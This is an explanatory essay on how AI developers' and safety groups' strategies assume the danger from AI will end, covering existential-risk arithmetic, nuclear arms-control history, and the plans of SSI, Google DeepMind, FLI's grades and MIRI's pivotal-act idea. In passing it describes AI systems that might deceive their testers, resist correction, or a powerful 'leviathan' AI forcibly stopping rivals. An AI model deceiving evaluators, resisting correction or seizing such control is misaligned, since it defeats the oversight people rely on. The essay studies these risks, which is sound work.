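# What the strategies of AI developers and safety groups assume about how AI risk ends

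## Ending the danger from AI or managing it without end

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, reading medical scans or proving theorems. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies train a large neural network on text and other data, then on tasks and ratings of its answers, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They then test the system to find out what it can do.

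Nobody writes down a trained AI system's behaviour, so nobody can simply look up what it will do in a new situation. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and current methods for it are imperfect. Misalignment is more worrying in more capable systems. Several developers are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, and a superintelligent system with the wrong aims might successfully resist correction. A well-aligned system could also be dangerous, because its owners could use it to design weapons or take power. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would itself raise the risk of war between great powers, make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy.

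*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters, however large, from three permanent outcomes: irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment and human extinction. A death toll does not capture the difference, because humans might gradually lose control of their future for good without any great catastrophe. Existential risk usually means the chance of a permanent outcome, and catastrophic risk is a looser term that also covers recoverable disasters.

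Developers, safety groups and governments publish strategies for avoiding the dangers of AI. Most of these documents deal with next steps, such as which tests to run, which safeguards to add and which laws to pass. Few describe how the danger will end or mention that it may not. The strategies still make assumptions about whether and how it will end, and these endgame assumptions affect which next steps make sense.

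### Exit, management and deferral

A decisive exit is an event or achievement after which catastrophic risk from AI stays negligible. A worldwide ban on dangerous systems would be a decisive exit if it held. An alignment method that worked for systems of any capability would also be one if every developer used it.

Indefinite management means keeping the risk tolerable through effort with no planned end. In aviation, for example, regulators certify each new aircraft and investigate each crash. Flying gets safer, but nobody expects regulation to become unnecessary.

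Deferred exit lies between ending the danger and managing it without end. People manage the risk now and leave the decisive exit to later people or later AI systems. Some proposals to halt AI development also defer the exit, even though a halt can be drastic. The global moratorium in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* is mainly meant to buy time for work on alignment, governance or defences before development goes ahead. The halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would last until the field has good reason to think it can resume development safely.

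Discussions of these endings often conflate whether the risk falls for good with whether keeping it low takes continued effort. Suppose that governments set up an international authority with permanent inspectors, and that nobody can assemble enough computer chips to train a dangerous system without the inspectors noticing. Catastrophic risk from AI is then negligible, so the danger has ended in the sense that matters for survival. This is a decisive exit with upkeep, because the danger returns if governments stop paying the inspectors.

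The inspectorate and indefinite management differ in how much risk remains despite the effort. Aviation regulators aim for a crash rate that the public will tolerate, and after a crash, other aircraft remain and people can learn from what happened. An existential catastrophe happens only once, so it is much harder to say what rate would be tolerable.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

In 2024 the research organisation Convergence Analysis argued in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* that AI governance should aim above all at existential security, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible and will stay so, if not forever, then at least for as long as people need to plan the future carefully. The paper considers the objection that risk management is a continual process in which risk never becomes negligible. It replies that this approach is inadequate for existential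 risk, because any non-negligible amount makes a catastrophe "all but certain" given enough time.

The reasoning rests on a short formula. If the chance of catastrophe is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years is

survival = (1 − p)^n

At an annual risk of 1%, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. At 0.1%, it is about 90%, but the chance of surviving a millennium is again about 37%. Cutting the risk tenfold means that chance takes about ten times as long to fall to the same level. For any fixed annual risk above zero, the chance of survival still approaches zero as the number of years grows.

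The weak point is the assumption that the yearly risk stays fixed. In *Survival Strategies*, David Eubanks (2008) worked out what happens when it shrinks, for anything that can be lost only once, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. If each year's risk is a constant fraction b of the previous year's, an infinite future carries only as much risk as 1/(1 − b) years at the starting level. For example, if a 1% yearly risk halves every ten years, b is about 0.933 and the total risk is equivalent to roughly 15 years at 1%. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 0.99¹⁵, or 86%.

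So management can succeed, and the philosopher Toby Ord allows for that. His book *The Precipice* (2020) gave existential security its current meaning. *What is existential security?* quotes him at length describing a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". He thinks reducing it to zero is impossible. In his example, the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, which leaves a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He compares the total risk to a budget that generations must share. He also expects the decline to be easier than it looks, because a generation that builds sound institutions or comes to understand the risks better also lowers the risk for its successors, so constant effort could keep reducing the risk.

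Convergence Analysis could fairly answer that a risk that keeps halving soon becomes negligible, and that its argument was never about such a case. The argument counts against management under which the risk levels off, but it does not show that a society has to pass through a single decisive event to be safe.

A falling risk is not automatically enough, however. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the exact condition: long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk, the total of the risk over all future time, is finite. A risk of 1% in the first year, a half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on falls for ever, yet its total grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is nil. (Infinity is doing a great deal of work there. The chance of surviving the first million years on that path is still about 87%.)

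A floor under the yearly risk matters more in practice. Eubanks points out that a constant yearly chance of total destruction, however small, such as that from a giant comet, undoes everything gained by reducing other risks. For AI, the floor might be a small chance each year that governments quarrel and abandon their controls. The table gives the chance of getting through various periods, and its last row includes a floor of one in ten thousand a year.

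| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| The same, plus a constant 0.01% | 85% | 78% | 32% | 0 |

How much the zeros in the last column matter depends on how far ahead one looks. *What is existential security?* considers a risk that stays at one in 100 trillion a year in a universe that remains habitable for a trillion years. The total risk is about 1%, even if the annual risk never declines further. Convergence Analysis uses a much shorter horizon. Its test for an acceptable end state is an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. If the risk is constant, an expected thousand years means a risk of 0.1% a year. An expected 300 years means a third of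 a percent a year, or about a 28% chance of catastrophe in the first century. Such an end state fails the "all but certain" standard as surely as management does. It is better understood as a very long deferral that gives people a few centuries to find something more lasting.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe two mechanisms by which the risk could fall, summarized in the abstract of their 2025 version: new technology can supply solutions to old dangers, and growing wealth makes a society willing to pay more for safety. Under the second mechanism, risk first rises and then declines, as pollution has done in some countries that grew rich. Both mechanisms would make the present a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that people have mostly asserted this hypothesis without defending it well. Their model of wealth also assumes a planner who weighs safety against consumption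 for the whole of society, but no such planner sets the pace of AI development.

They also distinguish two kinds of risk, which changes what n counts. State risk comes from living at a certain level of technology. If the danger is that somebody misuses AI that already exists, each further year is another exposure, so n counts years. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology. If the danger lies in training each more capable system, n counts systems. In the simplest model of transition risk, taking the same steps faster leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping before the advanced ones lowers it. A moratorium limits n, while a developer who intends to keep building has to shrink p faster than new systems arrive. Nobody has measured p for AI, let alone its trend, so a claim that the risk is falling rests on judgement.

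### Three theories of victory

The phrase "theory of victory" in Convergence Analysis's title comes from military planning. A theory of victory has two parts, an endgame (the safe end state) and a strategy for getting there. The endgame must reduce existential risk to a negligible level for a very long time. It must also leave humanity's options open, since humanity could survive under a dictatorship it could never remove. The strategy must be plausible, so it cannot depend on every AI company voluntarily stopping tomorrow. It must also consist of actions people can take, which excludes hoping that a technical barrier happens to halt progress. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how hard alignment will be, so the theory should work across a range of possibilities for both. It may therefore be a set of conditional plans, with one endgame if alignment turns out to be easy and another if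 it does not.

Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates and does not choose between them.

The first is an AI moratorium, under which states agree to prevent, indefinitely, any AI development beyond a set threshold. While it holds, the systems that could cause an existential catastrophe do not exist. People could keep using weaker systems and lift the ban once they had robust safeguards. A moratorium is hard to enforce because each state has a reason to cheat if it thinks advanced AI would give a rival a decisive advantage, and the economic benefits tempt everyone. Enforcement would also get harder over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use for training. He wanted to lower the limit over the years because better algorithms let developers do more with less, so inspectors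 would have to look for ever smaller projects.

An "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that would solve the enforcement problem by forcibly preventing everyone else from building dangerous AI. Whoever first builds such a system might set up the leviathan alone, a step close to what MIRI has called a pivotal act, or several powers might set it up together. This option comes closest to ending the danger without human upkeep, which also makes it frightening, because any mistake in its construction could be permanent. The economist Samuel Hammond has argued for a bounded version that stays under human control. Convergence Analysis replies that whoever holds the controls becomes a point of failure for others to exploit. The plan also works only if the first such system is aligned. If that system is more likely to have the wrong aims than an ordinary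 moratorium is to fail, building it makes matters worse. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the race to build it may be worse still, since a rival that believes it is about to lose everything has little reason to hold off an attack. They argue that the race is self-defeating on the very assumptions that tempt the United States to enter it, namely that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive.

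The last candidate is defensive acceleration, in which governments and companies speed up technologies that protect people, such as cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, until defence durably outpaces attack. It forbids nothing permanently, though some offensive technologies would have to wait for matching defences. Convergence Analysis counts success here as existential security, but doubts that profit-seeking companies would achieve it without public money, incentives and some outright prohibitions. It is also hard to tell beforehand which technologies favour the defender. Of the three candidates, this one most resembles indefinite management, because the risk stays negligible only while defenders keep their lead, and each new offensive technology could end that lead.

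### What became of the plans to end the nuclear danger

People faced the same choice earlier with nuclear weapons, and some saw it within days of the first bombing. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was still writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) when he heard about the second explosion, over Nagasaki. He wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would own the world's uranium, take over all existing bombs and the plants that made them, and have armed forces strong enough to protect all of this. He thought that once the authority existed, it would be irresistible and wars would cease. The plan was meant to end the danger for good, though it would take a lot of continuing work to maintain. Russell feared it was "Utopian" because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its arms. He also described a less desirable alternative, in which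 America would insist on disarmament everywhere outside its own alliance while it alone had the bomb, and fight one or two brief wars if necessary, but he doubted that Washington would do it.

Albert Einstein proposed a world government founded by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, to which all three would commit their entire military strength. TIME's *Einstein on Politics* reports that he was impatient with gradual steps because, while they were under way, America would still be keeping the bomb to itself and giving others no reason to trust its motives. The magazine added that practical internationalists had met his plan for drafting the world government's constitution with "a polite silence".

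Governments negotiated over a version of this idea in 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a board of consultants, following the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended in March that an Atomic Development Authority own and run the facilities, materials and processes needed to make bombs. Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations in June and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a convention banning the weapons first and measures to ensure compliance afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls, while the Soviet Union wanted no outside control and was working on its own bomb. The plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in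 August 1949, ending four years in which only the United States had the weapon.

Both men adapted. In December 1947, The Spectator (1947) reported on a speech in which Russell dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile and spoke well of the control and inspection proposed in 1946. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), Einstein accepted that America must stockpile bombs, but only for deterrence. Neither man thought these measures were a solution. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which they signed with nine other scientists, called for the abolition of war itself. It described an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as welcome "only as a first step", because both sides would start making them again once a war began.

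Instead, the world got deterrence and a system of inspections. According to a history page from the US government's Y-12 National Security Complex, the 1946 report judged inspection a poor method of control, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on it today. Deterrence has coincided with eight decades in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. But Convergence Analysis argues that deterrence does not count as existential security, because it works only to the extent that nuclear powers act rationally.

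Late in the Cold War, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman applied (1 − p)^n, the chance of surviving n events that each carry a risk p of catastrophe, to deterrence in *Nuclear War*. He compared deterrence to Russian roulette, where adding chambers to the revolver delays the death but doesn't prevent it. In this comparison, every crisis, small war and computer fault is a pull of the trigger. American systems alone produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Hellman did not think disarmament would be enough to end the danger, because people would still know how to build the weapons. He thought it would end only if nations changed how they think about war.

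Estimates of the yearly risk are necessarily rough. Hellman conceded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody can tell 1% a year from 2%, but argued that one can rule out figures that are far too high or too low. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters and estimated the risk at about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Most such wars would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe, so these figures are not values of p for human extinction. At a constant 1.1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is about 41%, so the absence of one since 1945 provides little reassurance.

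The risk of nuclear war also hasn't declined steadily, as successful management would require. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk rises from roughly 1.2% to 17%. These figures are his personal estimate, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rose.

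AI is only partly comparable to nuclear weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, which have one use, AI has countless peaceful uses. Few states can build nuclear weapons, and satellites and inspectors can often see the work in progress, but a thief can copy a trained AI model. AI might also pursue aims of its own, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. Convergence Analysis observes that these differences would each make a ban on dangerous AI harder to agree on or more urgent. A ban is less urgent in one respect, because AI can strengthen defence as well as attack, whereas a bomb cannot stop another bomb already on its way.

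The upkeep of nuclear safety has meanwhile slipped. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arms, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal for both sides to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. In late September, the two countries had no arms control treaty in force. The Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun, and said he expected them to be very lengthy (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

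## How to tell which ending a public strategy assumes

Anyone who read New START could find out when it would expire. Strategies for AI seldom contain such a clause. A reader who wants to know how the authors expect the danger to end usually has to work it out from sentences they wrote for other purposes. Five questions help:

1. What event or state would count as the end of the danger?
2. Would safeguards lapse after that, or continue?
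3. Who is supposed to bring it about?
4. Which mistakes do the authors expect people to recover from?
5. What would make the authors stop, or declare the job done?

A developer can finish its project while the danger continues. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence, a rival could still build a misaligned one. Building the aligned system ends the danger only if its owners then stop everyone else, or if every other developer adopts the same method. A company that leaves this step out of its strategy has told readers only when its own work will be finished.

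Safeguards that continue after the supposed end don't prove that a strategy assumes indefinite management, since permanent inspectors could in principle hold the risk at a negligible level. The reader also has to look for how much risk the authors would accept. Authors who defer the ending tend to leave it to governments, future researchers or later AI systems. They expect the risk to end but have not planned how, so the reader should also check whether the people they have in mind ever agreed to take on the work.

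The most revealing part of a strategy is often its treatment of mistakes, because writers show their assumptions there without meaning to. Anyone who proposes to learn from failures assumes that someone will be left to learn, as there is after an air crash. That approach is not open to those who think the first superintelligence has to work on the first try. A strategy can consistently assume that people will be able to learn from the failures of today's systems but not from those of much stronger ones, but it then depends on recognising the boundary between them before crossing it.

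People can stop work because it has become too dangerous or because the danger is over. Developers' safety frameworks, the published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, deal almost entirely with the first kind of stopping. If nobody can describe an observation that would show the danger is over, a strategy hardly amounts to a plan for ending it.

### What counts as evidence

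An explicit statement is the best evidence because readers don't have to infer anything. Convergence Analysis, for instance, wrote that AI governance should aim at existential security.

The next thing to check is a strategy's conditions, which words such as "until", "unless" and "before" can signal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a halt with a condition for lifting it, so it assumes that development will continue one day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. "Before each step" implies that there would be more than one step and that the condition would apply to each.

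Deadlines and budgets are weaker evidence. A company that funds a team for four years to solve a problem presumably thinks the problem can be solved, whereas an inspectorate with permanent staff suggests that its funders expect to keep managing the risk. But governments fund almost everything one year at a time, including things they expect to need forever, and research grants end when the money runs out, whether or not the problem is solved. The most common evidence is silence about how the risk ends, which is also the weakest.

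### Where the procedure can mislead

A group that doesn't say how AI risk ends does not necessarily expect to manage it indefinitely. Its members may never have discussed the ending, may disagree about it, or may have thought it didn't belong in a document about next year's tests. A group can also believe in a decisive ending without having a plan to reach it. In 2022, staff at MIRI believed that developers should aim for a single act that would end the acute risk period, MIRI's term for the time during which AI could cause a global catastrophe and nothing yet reliably prevents it. But when a reader asked for MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, a staff member replied that it did not currently have one.

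A chief executive's essay is not company policy either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as setting out a five-part vision for AI legislation along with steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Only the steps are evidence of what the company does, since the vision depends on laws that Amodei hopes legislators will pass and that Anthropic cannot pass itself.

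Some strategies are also written for people who can sue or fine the author. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's amended S-1, the document in which a company describes itself to prospective shareholders, warned that the company might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The warning is startling, but lawyers put such warnings in these filings because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company left out. Regulators have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, reports that five of them published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A framework written to satisfy a law will follow that law's idea of risk management, whatever the company privately thinks about how AI risk ends.

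So the procedure recovers what a text takes for granted. It can't settle what the writers believe, and still less whether they are right.

### The 2022 challenge to publish a plan

Readers would have less to infer if developers published their plans. In December 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote up a request for them to do so on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment research, which Bensinger summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had any plan, even a secret one.

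Yudkowsky and Soares thought a plan was worth publishing even if events did not follow it, because writing one forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and notice when new evidence has overturned an assumption. The plan could branch where the company expected to learn more later. It could also be vague in places, since a company might not want to reveal how to build more capable systems, or might spoil a good but strange idea by explaining it badly in public. But they would not accept an intention to work out how to build AGI and then be especially conscientious once it had arrived.

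One reader thought Bensinger should have shown the two companies a draft of MIRI's criticism, since contacting them would have taken little time and most readers could not do it themselves. Someone else replied that a norm of clearing criticism with its targets had already kept important things from being said. Bensinger agreed with that reply, and offered to publicise any response showing that MIRI was wrong. Another reader doubted the factual claim. He would have been very surprised if the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed view or no clear document. That distinction matters for reading strategies, because a company whose staff disagree about the ending will probably publish a strategy that doesn't specify one.

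Soon afterward, in March 2023, Anthropic published its *Core Views on AI Safety*, and two of DeepMind's alignment researchers posted an overview of their team's strategy. These documents may not have been responses to the challenge, since work on them may have begun earlier.

Another request came in January 2025, when Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what the plan was if AGI came within a few years. Herd observed in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that people had replied with fairly complete plans for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do). He thought that both only support alignment or act as a backstop for it, and that nobody had a good enough plan for reaching aligned AGI itself. If he is right, the replies covered how to manage the danger better than how to end it.

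### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it would build superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. It said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

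In its 2024 statement, SSI was explicit about how its project would end but said almost nothing about how the danger from AI would end. The plan looks like a decisive exit because it has one definite goal, which a small team would reach by solving a technical problem. That goal is a product, though, and SSI did not explain what a safe superintelligence would do about unsafe ones built elsewhere, or whether anyone would still need to watch the safe one. It also gave no test for when a system was safe enough. SSI seems to plan to make its mistakes in the laboratory, before the public has access to anything.

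Sutskever filled in much of this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change, because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because there was value in letting people see the most powerful AI. He thought reading an essay about AI was no substitute for watching an AI do things. Over the previous year, he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance.

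Patel argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed faults and fixed them, and he could not see why superintelligence would be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. He compared the system he had in mind to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, and said its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

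That comparison changes what "safe" could mean at release. If a system keeps learning after release, earlier tests cover only the system as it was then. Someone would have to keep checking it, or have very good reason to think its aims will stay the same whatever it learns. Sutskever still treats some errors as unrecoverable. He wants the first real superintelligence to be aligned and to care for sentient life, including people. He would also like to cap the power of the strongest systems, but said he was not sure how.

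He is clearest about what comes after success. If the first several superintelligent systems care for sentient life, he can see things going well "at least for quite some time". He treats the long run as a separate problem, because political arrangements wear out and new ones replace them. One possibility is that everyone has a personal AI that earns money and argues for their interests. He considers that precarious, since people would only read their AI's reports and no longer take part. His other answer is that people become partly AI through a much more advanced brain implant, so that they understand what their AI understands. He said he does not like this solution.

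This strategy assumes a deferred ending, in which aligning the first systems brings a good period of unknown length and a lasting settlement comes later, possibly through a change in human beings that its proponent would rather avoid. He no longer treats reaching that ending as one company's job. He expects competitors to work together on safety, governments to step in as AI becomes visibly powerful, and companies' strategies to converge.

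An interview with a founder has the same limits as an essay by a chief executive, and SSI's conduct is hard to interpret. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing any notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This fits its original plan. That month NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said that SSI intended to launch its first language model within days, though no public launch seems to have followed. If SSI does release a model, the release will be equally consistent with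 Sutskever's new belief in gradual release and with the wishes of investors who have put in billions of dollars.

### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind in April 2025, lists its own assumptions, so the reader has less to infer. It assumes that AI will keep advancing through broadly the present methods, that its abilities won't stop at the human level, that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that AI may speed up its own development by automating research. It also assumes that progress will be approximately continuous, so a modest increase in computing power and research effort won't produce a huge jump in ability.

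Much of the approach depends on continuity, meaning that each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before. If that holds, tests on today's system reveal something about the next one, and problems should appear while they are still small enough to fix. But Shah and colleagues measure continuity against computing power and effort, not time. If AI takes over the research, so much effort could go into a few months that AI advances by many small steps before testers finish examining the first.

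A smooth rise in ability can still have abrupt effects. A system slightly better than its predecessor may be the first that can deceive its testers, and the tests would then give false reassurance when they mattered most. A smooth rise also does not imply that the risk falls fast enough from one system to the next for the total risk to stay finite.

Judged by the five questions, the paper is closest to indefinite management. Shah and colleagues do not describe an event that would end the danger. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers train the model to be aligned, and they also monitor it and restrict its access to limit the harm if training has failed. The second line makes sense only if people can catch a misaligned model and recover. Decisions to go ahead would rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a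 particular use. Each new system would need its own safety case, so the need for them would continue indefinitely.

This reading needs a large qualification, because the technical measures that Shah and colleagues propose address only two of the four sources of harm they identify, misuse and misalignment. The other two are honest mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, without any one of them being at fault. A race between companies or states is one example, and whether the danger ever ends may depend on how such races end. The paper is a plan for engineers, so its omission of an exit is weak evidence of what the company's leaders expect.

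Google DeepMind's newer commitments cover more risks but loosen the conditions for halting. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with updating its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. It also lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as developers that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. It is also unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives, so the company's conditions for stopping are weaker evidence of which ending its strategy assumes.

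### How outside experts grade the plans

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents and partly from a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, using absolute standards and weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades. One of the six areas is existential safety, which has four indicators.

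| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Reviewers' findings that bear on its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Should reverse its retreat from pause commitments |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Called for global institutions that could slow development; its leaders can overrule its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | No clear authority to halt a deployment |
| Meta | D+ | F | Has provisions on loss of control, but needs measurable thresholds |
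| Z.ai | D- | F | Defers to government guidance |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | Defers to government guidance |
| xAI | F | F | No sign that it engages with existential safety |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Defers to government guidance |
| Mistral | F | F | Leaders play down the risk and offer no strategy for control or alignment |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The Institute's written findings give C- as the highest grade, but no grade in its table is above D+. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported similar grades for this area in the previous edition, all Ds and Fs. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive work, such as Google DeepMind's commitments to monitoring, but judged it "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.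 One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

The grades partly reward paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that they do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Companies that keep quiet may also look worse than they are. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and all four failed on existential safety. Not answering can't fully explain the failing grades, since Meta and Z.ai answered and also failed.

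The judging is harder to check because individual reviewers' grades are confidential. An outsider cannot tell whether the seven agreed or a few harsh markers pulled down the average. Several members of the panel have long warned publicly about extreme risks from AI, and one, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A company whose leaders think those risks are remote could fairly say that its F reflects a disagreement about the danger more than a failure to prepare for it. But the reviewers' complaint about abandoned pause commitments does not depend on how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is, because the companies made those commitments themselves.

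A single letter grade covers research, monitoring, policy proposals and plans, which is its main drawback for finding endgame assumptions. A company with a careful plan for permanent management could get the same grade as one with a careful plan for a decisive exit, and companies with quite different views can all get failing grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek leave the matter to the government, while Mistral's leaders seem to doubt that there is much danger.

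## MIRI: from one decisive act to an international halt

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, trains no frontier models, so the Future of Life Institute does not grade it. Its leaders have written more openly than most developers about how the danger from AI might end. Until about 2022, they hoped a careful team would build an AI that could end the danger with one decisive act. Since 2023, they have asked governments to stop anyone from building an AI that powerful.

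MIRI had reversed its position before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a greater intelligence would also have better morals. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky looked into this and decided he had been completely wrong. The organisation turned to alignment around 2003.

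### Reasoning backward from a good future

MIRI (2017) described its view of the path to safety in a fundraising appeal. It worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have led there, until it reached something people could do immediately.

The outcome MIRI wanted was the best possible long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI said it knew very little about what that future would look like, and it feared that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous AI. That period could start only after the acute risk period had ended, because nobody can deliberate calmly while another team may be months away from destroying the world.

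MIRI expected that ending the danger would take a powerful new technology, and that AGI would arrive before any other technology that could do it. It therefore thought the most likely route to safety was a project that built an AGI and gave it a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger. MIRI thought the builders should give the system only the capabilities those tasks required, because alignment was very hard and each added capability would make it harder.

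A project could do this only if its technological lead was long enough to leave time for safety work. Its engineers would also have to be able to explain what every part of the system's thinking was doing, much as a security engineer can explain why a well-built program has no hidden holes. MIRI did not expect people to be able to add this understanding later without delays of several years, so researchers would have to choose understandable designs from early on. MIRI focused its own research on this last requirement. Developers instead scaled up neural networks whose workings they still cannot explain in anything like that detail. MIRI also knew of no project that met its standards for a leading project, which included tight security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good.

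*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. Some readers had mistaken it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. Others had misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was advising developers to do as little alignment work as they could get away with.

In MIRI's 2017 strategy, one project ends the acute risk period with a single large action, which MIRI's staff call a pivotal act. People decide what to do with superintelligence later, when they have time to think.

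### The act that is easiest to align

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict because people could otherwise call almost any project pivotal by claiming that it helps somehow. The entry compares the future to a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black ones fatal. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Curing cancer does not count, nor does a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although such a card is highly desirable.

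In one of Arbital's examples, operators forbid an AI to model human minds in any detail but let it do molecular engineering. The AI builds machines that scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so each copy does about 27 years of thinking in a day. The copies would have practically unlimited time to check their work, without the time pressure everyone else is under. This would not save the world by itself, because they might still fail to solve alignment.

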